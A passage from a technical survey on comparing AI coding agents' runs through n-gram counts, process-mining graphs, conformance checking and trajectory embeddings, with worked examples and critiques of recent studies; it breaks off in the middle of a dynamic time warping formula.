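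An n-gram must have a length of at least $g+2$ to include two events with $g$ others between them. If the agent read two files between its main actions instead of one, its run would be S R R E R R T R R X. Swapping the edit and the test would then leave all the trigrams unchanged, so detecting the swap would take 4-grams. Real agents often read several files between an edit and a test, and the number varies from run to run.

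No value of $n$ reveals the argument change, unless the alphabet gives the file with the answer its own symbol.

A bigram can be common just because its events are common, even if the agent has no preference about order. If 78% of an agent's calls are reads and their order is random, about 61% of its bigrams will be R R, since $0.78 \times 0.78 \approx 0.61$. To separate order from frequency, the analyst can divide a bigram's observed share by the product of its two events' shares. In the baseline, reads make up 3/7 of the calls, so about 18% of the bigrams would be R R by chance. The observed share is zero because this agent always does something else between reads.

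### The cost of longer n-grams

Counts of longer n-grams preserve nearly everything in the counts of shorter ones. Bigram counts can be recovered from trigram counts, and the histogram from bigram counts, apart from a correction at the ends of runs. But longer n-grams need a much larger table. With 20 event types, there are 400 possible bigrams, 8,000 trigrams and 160,000 4-grams.

*Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) suggests at least 20 occurrences of a pattern for reliable analysis. For 8,000 possible trigrams, that means 160,000 observed trigrams, or about 3,300 runs of 50 calls, even if all trigrams were equally common. In practice, a few are very common and most never occur. The baseline uses only five of the 125 trigrams that its five events allow. Having so few distinct trigrams keeps the tables manageable, but differences due to chance are most common among patterns that occur a handful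 of times in each population.

When agents have few tools, it is feasible to test every possible bigram. In *AgentHop* (2026), a benchmark of questions about networks of scientific papers, agents have seven tools and therefore 49 possible bigrams. The study tests each one for an association with accuracy across 19 models and corrects for the number of tests. It records whether a run contains the bigram rather than how often, so one repetitive run can't dominate the count, although longer runs still have more chances to contain any given bigram.

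The paper also reports each model's most frequent trigram as a kind of fingerprint. Seven tools give 343 possible trigrams, so keeping only the most frequent one discards most of the table. If a model's top two trigrams are almost tied, its fingerprint could differ between two samples even when its behaviour hasn't changed.

### Positions and gaps

Analysts can recover some order with fewer features by recording where in the run each event happens. If they split each run into halves, an alphabet of 20 events gives 40 event-and-position combinations, compared with 8,000 possible trigrams. In the running example, the baseline's edit falls in the first half and its test in the second, while the order change reverses them, so these counts distinguish the two populations.

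Counting calls by thirds would miss the order change if the seven calls were divided into groups of two, three and two. The middle third is E R T in the baseline and T R E in the order change, and the counts are identical in all three parts. This method loses the order inside each part, so which reorderings it detects depends on where the cuts fall.

Counting actions by their position in a run shows how a typical run proceeds. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, found that about half the actions in the first fifth of runs by OpenHands, a general coding agent, were exploration and search. In the last fifth, three quarters were writing fixes, reproducing the bug or running tests. Developers' own sessions in the data of Baumann and colleagues follow a similar order, with reading and searching before edits and build commands.

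Because runs differ in length, these studies usually express an action's position as a percentage of the run, which depends on both the action's timing and the run's length. In the mixture change, the edit is always the third call, as in the baseline, but that is 60% of the way through a five-call run and 33% of the way through a nine-call run.

The same effect may explain part of nilenso's finding that Sonnet 4.5 started editing at 35% of its run and GPT-5 at 50%. Sonnet's runs averaged 77.5 steps and GPT-5's averaged 59.5, which puts the first edit at about step 27 for Sonnet and step 30 for GPT-5. These products of averages are only rough, but they suggest that the agents differ mainly in how long they continue after they start editing. Counting steps from a fixed landmark, such as the first edit, avoids the problem.

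Another partial remedy is to use gapped patterns, which require one event to come after another but allow other events in between. The pattern "an edit, then a test at some later point" holds in every baseline run, none of the order-change runs and half of the mixture runs. This pattern alone is enough to distinguish both changes from the baseline, without trigrams.

However, someone has to think of the question first and word it carefully. A run that edits, tests and then edits again satisfies the pattern even though its final code was never tested. Requiring "a test after the last edit" would be safer. Limiting the gap between events makes them more likely to be related, and Oderinwale's ProcGrep does this when it looks for a test within five steps of an edit. Algorithms such as PrefixSpan can search for all frequent gapped patterns without a predefined question, but the number of candidates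 grows even faster than the number of n-grams.

Deleting events can sometimes also make the change easier to find. Without the reads, the two sequences become S E T X and S T E X, whose bigrams differ. This is consistent with the rule that processing cannot increase a distance, because the analyst deleted the reads from the original sequences, not from the bigram table. Deletion works when the deleted events don't matter to the question. If the question were whether the agent reads a file before changing it, deleting the reads would remove the evidence needed to answer it.

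### Repeated actions in failed runs

Bouzenia and Pradel used 4-grams of actions to compare successful runs with failed ones. They sampled 40 runs each from the agents OpenHands, RepairAgent and AutoCodeRover, including about 10 successes per agent. The 120 runs contained 2,822 steps. They sorted the actions into eight categories, such as exploring, generating a fix and running tests. They mapped known tools to categories automatically and labelled the rest by hand. They tried several values of $n$ and chose four because it gave the richest set of recurring patterns.

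RepairAgent's successful runs alternated fix attempts with exploring or explaining the code, while its failed runs often made one fix attempt after another. Failed OpenHands runs had more unbroken cycles of exploring and searching, or of testing and fixing. Bouzenia and Pradel conclude from this that successful runs balance different kinds of action, while failed runs repeat actions without adapting.

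The sample is small for 4-grams. Eight categories allow 4,096 of them, and AutoCodeRover's runs averaged only six steps, or about three 4-grams each. Its ten or so successful runs would supply about 30 in total. The comparison also can't establish whether the action patterns cause failure or result from it. RepairAgent continues until it finds a fix or reaches a limit, so when it can't find one it will produce a string of failed fixes whatever its habits are. Its failed runs averaged 40 steps, against 22 for successful ones.

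Larger data sets show the same association. *Your Agent Has a Genome* covers 2,000 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used research harness. Four edits in a row occurred an average of 4.9 times per failed run and 0.8 times per successful run. These averages may exaggerate how common the pattern is, because overlapping windows count one long streak many times. Ten consecutive edits contain seven of these 4-grams, so a few extreme runs could account for much of the gap.

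Oderinwale counted runs instead, which avoids that problem. For DeepSeek-V3 in the Moatless harness, 43% of runs had a streak of five or more edits. Of those, 80% failed, compared with 59% of runs without a streak. For Claude 3.5, 11% of runs with a streak passed, compared with 26% of runs without one. The link between edit streaks and failure therefore holds across several agents and two ways of counting. But none of these comparisons rules out the possibility that harder tasks cause both the streaks and the failures.

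### Identifying an agent from its habits

If two agents produce different n-grams, a program should be able to tell from a run which agent produced it. Oderinwale tested this on SWE-bench runs by ten agents, with 278 to 499 runs per agent. The following table lists some of the bigrams that most distinguish an agent from the others. The factor measures how strongly the agent overuses the bigram relative to a baseline, and the last column gives the bigram's share of all the agent's bigrams.

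| Agent | Bigram | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 in DARS | search, create file | 31.6 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 in Moatless | edit, submit | 15.7 | 6.4% |
| Claude 3.5 in Agentless | test, test | 12.5 | 11.1% |
| Claude 3.7 in SWE-agent | create file, test | 9.7 | 2.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B in SWE-agent | create file, test | 6.0 | 2.3% |
| Claude 4 in SWE-agent | read, read | 5.0 | 60.3% |
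| GPT-4o in SWE-agent | test, edit | 3.3 | 14.1% |
| Claude 3.5 in SWE-agent | test, edit | 2.5 | 11.5% |

A classifier identified the agent behind unseen runs 85.7% of the time, against 11.1% for guessing. (The 11.1% corresponds to nine agents, not ten, and several of the paper's results leave out SWE-agent-LM-32B.) The classifier might have recognised tasks instead of habits, so Oderinwale also tested it with no task shared between the training and test data. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

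Telling these agents apart is easier than telling models apart, because their harnesses also differ. The three agents with the highest factors each run in a harness that no other agent uses, and they supply 900 of the nine agents' 2,639 runs. A program that recognised only those three harnesses would identify the agent in 34% of the runs. Within SWE-agent, the differences can be small. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 have the same most distinctive bigram, as do GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the two agents that were hardest to tell apart. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the habits in the table are weak evidence of how current models behave.

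Oderinwale also measured Jensen-Shannon divergences between agents. SWE-agent-LM-32B is a *distilled* model: its developers trained it on the runs of a stronger teacher, Claude 3.7. The divergence between student and teacher was 0.25, while models from different generations of one family averaged 0.518. The student and teacher also have the same most distinctive bigram. This suggests that the student inherited some of its teacher's habits, but a single student and teacher can't establish that distillation generally has this effect.

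The divergence between runs of the same model in two harnesses was 0.533, so changing the harness altered the distribution of actions about as much as moving to another model generation. This value, too, depends on the alphabet. ProcGrep's learned vocabulary has a single symbol for a whole Agentless run, which would make the divergence close to 1, so the published figure was probably computed from the basic actions.

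Badertdinov and Golubev offer a better test of whether models behave in distinctive ways. They split 413 Python repositories into two halves and computed an average profile for each of 111 agents on each half. They then matched each profile from one half to the most similar profile in the other. Random matching would pair an agent with itself 0.9% of the time. Using only how often the agent explored, read, edited and tested, the match was correct 62.6% of the time. Adding four more features raised this to 85.1%. Accuracy was 85.5% among the 107 agents that used the same harness, so differences between harnesses do not explain the result.

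Three of the four added features depend on the order of actions. One is the rate at which consecutive actions change category, which can be computed from bigrams alone. The other two are gapped patterns, which record whether the agent inspected its changes after the last edit and whether it finished without a passing test after changing files. The fourth feature, the entropy of the actions, measures how evenly they are spread over the categories and can be computed from a full histogram. Most of the added information, though perhaps not all, therefore comes from order.

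In a second experiment, with 16 agents and five programming languages, ten action shares alone identified the agent in 87.5% of the comparisons. The complete profile, which adds entropy and the rate of switching, raised this only to 90.3%. A detailed histogram seems to capture much of the information that sequence features add to a coarse one.

Each of these profiles averages hundreds of runs, whereas ProcGrep's classifier used a single run, so the similar percentages do not mean that matching and classification were equally hard. The agents in the first experiment may also have attempted different mixtures of tasks, which Badertdinov and Golubev caution could have helped the matching.

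### Recent models in one harness

The largest comparison of this kind also holds the tasks fixed. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models on three benchmarks, five times per task, for a total of 138,600 runs. Later additions brought the total to about 154,000. All the models used the same basic harness, and Claude Opus 4.6 assigned each tool call to categories from a fixed list. They then plotted the shares of editing and testing against position in the run.

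Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved 80.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, but their runs were structured differently. Opus wrote and ran its own small test scripts from early on, edited most in the middle, and spent much of the last part on the project's existing tests. Gemini used its own scripts at a high, steady rate almost throughout and turned to the existing tests only near the end. A histogram with a single category for testing would not show which kind of test each model ran, and one that ignored the position of actions in the run would not show when they happened.

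The models received different instructions, however. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models worked better with a numerical target, such as making more than 50 tool calls. Gemini responded to the same prompt with empty calls, so it was asked to use tools as much as possible. These prompts may explain some of the difference between the two curves. Tool use also varied with the tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, where fixes need more lines of code, both models used a larger share of their calls for editing, and testing with their own scripts declined, most sharply for Gemini.

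Averaging by position also brings back the problem of the mixture change. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini wrote its fix in a single edit in 77% of its runs, and Opus did so in 70%. The point at which a run got halfway to its solution varied more than twice as much for Gemini as for Opus, with an interquartile range of 0.36 of the run against 0.15. Many single edits at scattered times average out to a low, flat curve. Gemini's share of edits is low along its whole curve, which might suggest that it edits a little at a time, even if no individual run looks like that.

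## What do process-mining graphs add to sequence counts?

A table of n-grams lists short fragments of runs but doesn't show how they fit together. Process mining joins the fragments into a graph of the whole process. The field developed around business software, such as the systems insurers use to log each stage of a claim. Process miners use these logs to find out how staff handle claims in practice. Agent logs have the same form, so researchers have begun to apply the same methods to agents.

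### Event logs, cases and variants

*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) defines an event as a record of at least a case, an activity and a time. A case is one execution of the process, such as one insurance claim or one agent run. An activity is a type of step, such as E or T in the running example. An event log is the collection of all cases. Process miners say that cases with exactly the same sequence of activities belong to the same variant.

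Counting variants is enough to detect two of the changes in the running example. All 100 baseline runs follow the variant S R E R T R X. After the order change, all runs follow a single different variant, and after the mixture change, they split into two variants with 50 runs each. Neither population shares a variant with the baseline, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the baseline is 1 in both cases. The argument change doesn't alter the variant, so variant counts miss it.

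Real populations are much less tidy, because a single extra file read creates a new variant. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve public data sets of agent runs and found that most of the runs held out for testing followed a complete sequence that occurred nowhere in the rest of the data. When nearly every run is its own variant, comparing variants is little better than comparing raw trajectories.

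### The directly-follows graph

The most common process-mining graph avoids this problem by recording only which event comes immediately after which. To build it for the baseline, the analyst adds a start marker and an end marker to each run:

$$\text{start} \to S \to R \to E \to R \to T \to R \to X \to \text{end}.$$

The graph has one node for each event type, so the three reads share the node R. The analyst draws an arrow for each pair of adjacent events and counts how often each pair occurs.

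| Arrow | start → S | S → R | R → E | E → R | R → T | T → R | R → X | X → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The graph contains the bigram counts and how often each event starts or ends a run. The order change and the mixture change alter neither, so they produce the same eight arrows with the same counts. The argument change doesn't affect the sequence, so all four populations have the same graph.

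Cho and colleagues confirmed the equivalence with bigrams on real data. They used their graphs to predict the next event in a run, and on all twelve data sets the average error was within 0.0009 bits of that of a bigram model with a start marker.

They build the graph in two steps, and the second loses information. They first arrange the runs in a prefix tree, in which runs share a path for as long as their events agree. In the mixture change, both kinds of run share the path S R E R and then separate, one going to X and the other to T. The tree still contains every variant. They then merge all the points in the tree that end in the same event. The read after the search, the read after the edit and the read after the test become one node, so the graph no longer records what preceded each read.

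As a result, a reader can trace a path that no run took. The baseline graph has an arrow from S to R and another from R to X, which suggests that some runs search, read and submit without changing anything. If a program generated runs from the graph by choosing each arrow in proportion to its count, it would go from R to E, T or X with probability 1/3 each. It would produce the real baseline sequence only once in 27 runs, and half of its runs would never edit a file, although every actual run edits and tests.

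This looseness is an advantage for prediction. It let Cho and colleagues' graphs follow test runs whose complete sequences were new. The graphs still excluded at least 99.9% of the runs whose events the researchers had shuffled.

How much order a directly-follows graph loses depends on the agent. In the SWE-agent data, the uncertainty about the next event was 2.16 bits without context, 1.06 bits given the previous event, and 0.80 bits given the previous two. The graph therefore captures most of the short-range order, but also recording the event before last would remove about a quarter of the remaining uncertainty. Some of the order the graph captures comes from the harness. The events include messages as well as tool calls, and in one customer-service data set a user message always follows each of the agent's text messages.

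### What edge filtering removes

A graph of real runs can have so many arrows that analysts hide the rare ones. Cho and colleagues drop an arrow that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its node. Other tools let the user set a threshold.

Suppose 4 of 100 runs submit immediately after an edit, and the analyst hides arrows that fewer than 5% of runs use. The graph will show no direct path from editing to submission. If 6 runs of the next version do the same thing, the arrow will appear and the behavior will look new, although a difference between 4 and 6 runs could easily be chance. To avoid this, the analyst can use both populations combined to choose which arrows to show, and write each population's count beside them.

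Unequal sample sizes cause a similar problem, because rare arrows are more likely to turn up in a larger sample. Cho and colleagues calculate how many runs are needed to see every arrow at least once. If a graph has $r$ arrows, each of which occurs in at least a fraction $p$ of runs, then

$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\ln\frac{r}{\delta}$$

independent runs are enough, with a probability of at most $\delta$ of missing any. For the 51 arrows of the SWE-agent graph, $p = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$ give about 693 runs.

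This matters for one of their comparisons, which found little overlap between separate graphs of SWE-agent's successful and failed runs. The Jaccard index was 0.206, where 0 means nothing in common and 1 means identical. But 84% of the runs failed, so the failure graph had more than five times as many runs in which to pick up rare arrows. The unequal samples could explain at least some of the low overlap. From other measurements, they conclude that successful and failed runs have the same overall structure and differ in how often they use its parts.

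### Choice, loops and concurrency

Process miners have richer models than the directly-follows graph. *LLMs that Understand Processes* (2025) describes one, the process tree, which combines activities with four operators: sequence, choice, parallelism and looping.

Two steps are parallel, or concurrent, here if both happen and their order doesn't matter. Suppose half the runs search before they read a file and the other half read first. A directly-follows graph has arrows in both directions between search and read, which look like an agent alternating between the two. A model with concurrency can show that each happens once, in either order. This is useful for agents that request several calls in one step, since the order in the log may then be arbitrary.

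A richer notation does not by itself restore the order information lost in the graph. The inductive miner, a widely used discovery algorithm, divides the directly-follows graph into parts, then divides each part the same way. For the baseline, it would produce a model that starts with S and ends with X, with a loop between them: a read, then any number of repeats in which the agent edits or tests and then reads again. All four populations fit that model perfectly.

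A model like this has high fitness, meaning it can reproduce the runs, but low precision, meaning it also allows many sequences that never occurred. The extreme case is a flower model, in which any event can follow any other. When Cho and colleagues tried standard miners on ten of their data sets, the inductive miner's models had almost perfect fitness but a precision of only 0.10 to 0.46. The heuristics miner, which ignores infrequent connections, had a precision of 0.20 to 0.80. Its best result came from a telecom customer-service agent with an unusually constrained workflow.

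Deleting the reads allowed bigrams to detect the order change, and it also makes a precise model possible. The model mined from the baseline is then the strict sequence S E T X, which requires a test after the edit.

### Fitting one version to the other's model

Conformance checking compares a log with a model and locates the differences. The simplest score is replay fitness, the share of a run's events that the model allows. Every run in the running example scores 1 against the baseline's directly-follows graph, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. The strict sequence S E T X is a better reference.

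An alignment matches a run to the model event by event. An event that the model doesn't allow at that point costs 1, and so does a required event that the run leaves out. The alignment cost is the smallest total that can reconcile the two. For a run from the order change, one of the cheapest alignments is

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | S | T | E | – | X |
| Model | S | – | E | T | X |

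The early test is an extra event and the test after the edit is missing, so the cost is 2. A common way to turn this into a fitness score divides the cost by the worst possible one, in which nothing matches:

$$\text{fitness} = 1 - \frac{\text{alignment cost}}{\text{events in the run} + \text{events in the model's shortest path}}.$$

Here that is $1 - 2/(4+4) = 0.75$. The other populations can be scored in the same way.

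| Run, without reads | Found in | Deviation | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S E T X | baseline, argument change | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| S T E X | order change | test too early, none after the edit | 2 | 0.75 |
| S E X | half of the mixture change | no test | 1 | 0.86 |
| S E T T X | half of the mixture change | one extra test | 1 | 0.89 |

The average fitness of a new version shows only that something has changed, while the alignments also show where. If the analyst aligns all of version B's runs with version A's model and counts the deviations at each position, the order change produces 100 missing tests after the edit and the mixture change produces 50. The location isn't always unique. In the order change, another alignment with the same total penalty treats the edit as late instead of the test as early. Analysts can break such ties by penalizing some deviations more than others.

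Analysts also need to fit the runs in the other direction. A model mined from the mixture change would have to allow both no test and repeated tests, so a baseline run with one test would fit it perfectly, and the analyst would conclude that nothing had changed. Fitting a fresh sample of version A runs to version A's own model gives a third useful number, the deviation to expect when the agent is the same.

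High fitness does not by itself show that two agents behave alike. Cho and colleagues built one graph from the runs of four language models on a set of customer-service tasks and found that it could replay each model's runs with a fitness of 1.000. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes the structure of behaviour more than the model does. But a graph built from all four models' runs contains nearly every transition that any of them used, so it would replay them well however much they differed. Their stronger evidence is that graphs built separately for each model had 80–92% of their transitions in common. Even so, two agents can use the same transitions at very different rates.

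Their attempts to predict failure suggest that those rates matter more. Replay fitness distinguished failed runs from successful ones no better than guessing, scoring about 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Features such as how often a run visited each node and how many errors occurred there raised the score to as much as 0.94. This is a reason to compare the counts on the arrows, as well as which arrows exist, when comparing two agent versions.

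### Graphs with phases

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more detailed graph, called Graphectory, and uses it to study coding agents. Each node is a distinct action including its arguments, so viewing two files gives two nodes, while viewing one file twice gives a single node with a loop. One kind of edge follows the order of the actions. Another connects a directory to the files inside it and a file to its parts, which shows whether the agent narrowed its search or jumped around.

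Every action also belongs to a phase: localization (L), patching (P) or validation (V), with a general category for actions such as submitting. The rules for assigning phases depend on what the agent has already done. Running `pytest` counts as localization before the first patch, because the agent is trying to find or reproduce the bug, and as validation afterwards. Liu and colleagues then shorten each run to its sequence of phases. If the edits in the running example change source code and the reads don't open test files, the rules give these results.

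| Population | Calls | Phase sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | S R E R T R X | L P L V L |
| Order change | S R T R E R X | L P L |
| Mixture change, 50 runs | S R E R X | L P L |
| Mixture change, 50 runs | S R E R T R T R X | L P L V L V L |

The phases show both changes that the directly-follows graph didn't show. But the order change and the untested half of the mixture change have the same phase sequence, so the phases don't show the early test that reproduced the bug. The argument change doesn't affect the phases, but it may add a node to the full graph because the file with the answer has its own name.

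Liu and colleagues applied the method to SWE-agent and OpenHands, each with four models, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026), a later paper on their viewing tool, reports that 3,973 of the 4,000 attempted runs produced a non-empty record. On one bug that SWE-agent fixed with two different models, the sequence of localization (L), patching (P) and validation (V) phases was L P L P V with Devstral and L P with DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-V3 run never ran a test. Across all runs, those that solved their task almost always ended in validation, while failed runs often ended in localization or patching. With the same model, SWE-agent tended to leave localization sooner than OpenHands, whose prompt contains more detailed instructions.

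The context rules are a sensible way to handle commands that can serve several purposes, but they make the labels depend on when the agent makes its first edit. If a new version of an agent made a trivial edit at the start, many of its later tests would be labelled validation instead of localization, even if it ran the same tests. Liu and colleagues also summarise each agent by the longest phase pattern found in at least 30% of its runs. That pattern may be missing from up to 70% of the runs, so two agents with the same pattern can still behave differently most of the time.

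They also used the graphs to intervene during runs. A monitor sent SWE-agent a message when it repeated itself or skipped a phase. On 86 tasks where the agent had repeatedly shown these problems, the share of runs containing loops fell from 100% to below 10% with each of the three models tested. This drop overstates the change in the agent's behaviour, because the monitor deletes repeated steps from the record when it detects them. The share of tasks solved also rose, by 6.9 to 23.5 percentage points, but the researchers counted a task as solved without the monitor only if every repeated run succeeded.

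### Separating intended from unintended branches

A process graph shows where runs diverge, but the developer may have intended the divergence. In *Agentic AI Process Observability*, Fournier, Limonad and David distinguish decision points, where the agent's instructions call for a choice, from variation points, where runs diverge even though the instructions don't call for one.

Their test case was a calculator application with three agents. One broke a formula into parts, one calculated, and a manager was supposed to delegate. They ran it 290 times on the same input, $1+2-3*4/5$, so differences between runs could not come from the task. They defined each event type by both agent and tool, so addition by the calculator and addition by the manager were different events. In most runs the manager did some of the arithmetic itself, which could not be seen from a log of tool names alone. A less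 frequent path led to the tool for evaluating parentheses, because the model sometimes added parentheses to the formula, which has none.

Fournier and colleagues classify a split by writing it as a rule and using a language model to search the application's instructions for a matching statement. They tried this on the split after division, where either the calculator or the manager did the addition next. The language model labelled the rule as implied by the instruction that addition comes after division. That instruction explains why addition comes next but doesn't specify which agent should do it, and the developers had to notice this difference themselves.

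They then told the application that the manager had no tools. This reduced the problem, but only stricter wording in the task and the manager's description confined the tool calls to the calculator. The example is deliberately simple, with one formula in one framework, but it shows that a process graph can be compared with the agent's instructions instead of with a second version of the agent. In later work, *Semantic Feature Analysis* (David, Mulian and colleagues, 2026) uses a mined workflow graph as the first stage of an automatic method for repairing prompts.

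Fournier and colleagues also ask how many runs are needed to observe the branches at a split. In their data, 122 of the 290 runs reached the split after division. About 300 runs would have to reach it to give a 95% chance of seeing a branch that 1% of them take, which would require roughly 420 more runs of the whole application. Observing a branch deep inside a process therefore takes far more runs in total, because only some of them reach the split.

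### Comparing two prompts

In *COMPASS*, Dorsch, Henselmann and Harth come closer to comparing two agent versions. Their agent answers questions about semiconductor companies by writing database queries. It has one tool to search for an item, one to describe it, and one to run a query. They ran 69 questions ten times each with every version of the prompt, which gave 690 runs per version.

They first compared the graphs of successful and failed runs. The agent went straight from a search to a query, without looking at a description, 14% of the time in failed runs and 9% in successful ones. To reduce these premature queries, they added rules to the prompt about which action may follow which, and ran everything again. The new graphs showed that the share of premature queries across all runs had fallen from 10% to 5%.

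It is less certain whether the agent also became better. An accuracy score based on the query results rose from 0.66 to 0.70 on the simplest questions and from 0.16 to 0.26 on questions requiring three connected facts, but fell from 0.20 to 0.16 on those requiring four. Dorsch and colleagues suggest that the fixed order made the agent too rigid for the hardest questions. The labels "successful" and "failed" in the graphs were also the agent's own assessment. Its self-reported success rate fell from 69% to 65% under the new prompt, although accuracy improved on most kinds of question.

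### Time order and data dependency

All the graphs so far connect actions that are close in time. But adjacent calls may be unrelated, and a call may use a result from twenty steps earlier. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) instead connects calls through the data they produce and use.

The graph has nodes for tool calls and for data, such as files and returned values. An arrow leads from each call to its outputs, and another leads from an output to any later call whose arguments contain that output's identifier, file name or web address. Weaker clues, such as a number that appears in both an earlier result and a later argument, produce candidate connections that a language model can accept or reject. The system keeps these candidates separate from the exact matches so that a person can check them.

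Two runs can have different directly-follows graphs but the same dependency graph. For example, one agent fixing files A and B might read both files before editing them, while another finishes A before it opens B. Their event sequences are R R E E and R E R E (R for read, E for edit), so their directly-follows graphs differ. Their dependency graphs are the same because each edit uses the content of its own file. Conversely, if two agents both read A and then B, but one then edits only A and the other edits only B, their directly-follows graphs are identical but their dependency graphs differ.

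Dependency graphs could therefore help with the argument change in the running example. If the edit contains text that appears only in the file with the expected answer, a connection between them is evidence that the agent used the answer rather than just opening the file. But the graphs could miss the relation between an edit and a test, because the command `pytest` need not contain anything the edit returned, even though its outcome depends on the edited file. Representing this dependency would require tracking what changed on disk.

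Wu and colleagues compare runs by merging calls that have similar tools, inputs, outputs and positions in the graph, and recording which runs support each node and arrow. In a demonstration with three runs of a genetics agent, the highest-scoring run went directly from the data to the analysis, and the other two added detours. Three runs on one task can't show that detours lower the score. The researchers had marked 234 correct dependencies by hand across ten runs, but describe their evaluation as still under way. They also say that nobody has tested the method on very large collections of runs and that the merging weights need tuning. For now, time-order graphs are easier to compute reliably for thousands of runs, while dependency graphs are more promising for explaining particular differences between runs.

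### Are the graphs readable when every run is different?

The usual objection to process mining for agents is that their runs vary too much. Most cases of a business process roughly follow an official procedure, while an agent decides what to do at each step. A model that preserves all this variation can become enormous. RPNI, one algorithm that Cho and colleagues tried, had produced 59,510 states for the SWE-agent data when it reached its time limit.

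Their directly-follows graph of the same runs has 25 states, so these graphs don't have to be large. It is small because it merges every occurrence of an event, which also prevents it from detecting the order change. Models that preserve more of the order tend to grow as the runs become more varied.

Abstraction reduces the number of event types. Lin and colleagues, for instance, build workflow graphs with one node for each activity label. But abstraction can also make a graph too simple. When Cho and colleagues classified events only by whether the user, the agent or a tool had produced the message, four data sets were left with three event types or fewer, and the failure-prediction score fell by 0.05 to 0.20.

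Phases keep more of the order than a directly-follows graph does, but they require rules written for a particular kind of work. Localization, patching and validation make sense for bug repair, but a customer-service agent would need different phases. Phase sequences also still vary considerably. In Liu and colleagues' data, the average sequence had more than eight entries, and the longest had 188 phase changes.

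Another approach is to keep the detail and let people explore it. The raw logs in Jyu and colleagues' collection averaged 35,664 lines, while the graphs had about 35 nodes, each giving access to the original text. Merging repeated actions made the graphs only about 15% smaller, so most of the reduction comes from hiding the text. Five people used the graph viewer to find runs with features such as a command repeated at least twenty times. They answered correctly in 21 of 25 attempts, compared with 2 of 25 using a command-line viewer. However, they always used the command-line viewer first, and several tasks favoured a visual display.

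Filtering is the simplest remedy, but also the riskiest when the purpose is to find unwanted behaviour. Fournier and colleagues discovered the needless use of the parentheses tool because it appeared as an unusual, infrequent path in the graph. A stricter threshold could have removed that path.

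## What do trajectory embeddings capture that tool names do not?

Histograms, n-grams and directly-follows graphs reduce each call to its category, so they miss the changed argument in the running example and the difference in the text that came back. Embeddings retain some of this text by converting it into numbers.

### From text to vectors

A text embedding model converts a piece of text into a vector, a list of numbers with a fixed length, and texts with similar meanings receive vectors that point in similar directions. A common measure of difference is the cosine distance, which *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies to vectors from inside language models:

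$$d_{\cos}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. The shell command `cat config.py` and a call to a harness's file viewer share few words, but their embedding vectors may be close together even if no one has written a rule that classifies both as reads.

Analysts usually embed each step separately, because a whole run can exceed 100,000 tokens (word fragments) and many embedding models accept far fewer. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) turn each action and each result into a separate vector of 3,072 numbers. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* combines each action and its result into one vector of 768 numbers.

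An analyst can treat each of these step vectors as a separate point, or pool the vectors from each run into a single vector, so that each run is one point. Keeping the step vectors in order instead represents each run as a path.

### Averaging loses the order of steps

The simplest way to pool a run with step vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$ is to average them:

$$z = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k .$$

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Suppose that in the running example all calls of one type have the same text, and write $s, r, e, t, x$ for the five vectors. A baseline run and an order-change run then both have the pooled vector

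$$z = \frac{s + 3r + e + t + x}{7},$$

and the order change is invisible again. The coefficients are the shares in the run's histogram, so under this assumption the pooled vector contains no more information than the histogram.

In real runs, calls of the same type have different texts. A test before the edit will probably fail, and a test after a good edit will pass. If the embedded text includes the results, these two tests have different vectors, so the average for a run differs slightly depending on whether the test came before or after the edit. This difference comes from the test output and would disappear if the analyst embedded only the commands.

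The subset-selection method joins the mean with the standard deviation across steps and the vectors of the first, middle and last steps, for a total of $5 \times 768 = 3{,}840$ numbers. The three step vectors preserve some order in many runs, but they don't capture the difference in order between these two populations, because both start with S, have R as their fourth and middle call, and end with X. The standard deviation, like the mean, ignores order.

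The mixture change alters every run's pooled vector. Runs without a test lose the $t$ term, and runs with two tests have $2t/9$ instead of $t/7$. The hundred vectors form two separate groups instead of the baseline's one. Averaging all hundred would leave only the small shift seen in the averaged histogram.

The argument change finally becomes visible, provided the analyst embeds the arguments or the results. Let $r^*$ be the vector of the read that opens the answer file. In each of the ten affected runs, the pooled vector moves by

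$$\frac{r^* - r}{7}.$$

In a run of 50 steps, it would move by only a fiftieth of the difference, which ordinary variation could easily hide. If the steps are kept as separate points, the ten reads stay at their full distance from the others, but they are only 10 of 700 points. The embedding model must also give the answer file a noticeably different vector. If the file has an ordinary name and the analyst embedded only the command, $r^*$ and $r$ may be nearly the same.

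### Comparing paths of different lengths

A path keeps the order of steps, but two runs rarely have the same number of steps, so it isn't obvious which ones to compare. Dynamic time warping solves this by searching for the alignment with the smallest total distance between matched steps. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated users, explains that the alignment must start at the beginning of both sequences, finish at the end of both, preserve their order and advance by small moves. One step can match several neighbouring steps in the other run.

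Let $c(i,j)$ be the distance between step $i$ of one run and step $j$ of the other, and $W(i,j)$ the cost of the best alignment up to that point. Then

$$W(i,j) = \min\{W(i-1,j-1),\; W(i-1,j),\; W(i,j-1)\} + c(i,j),$$

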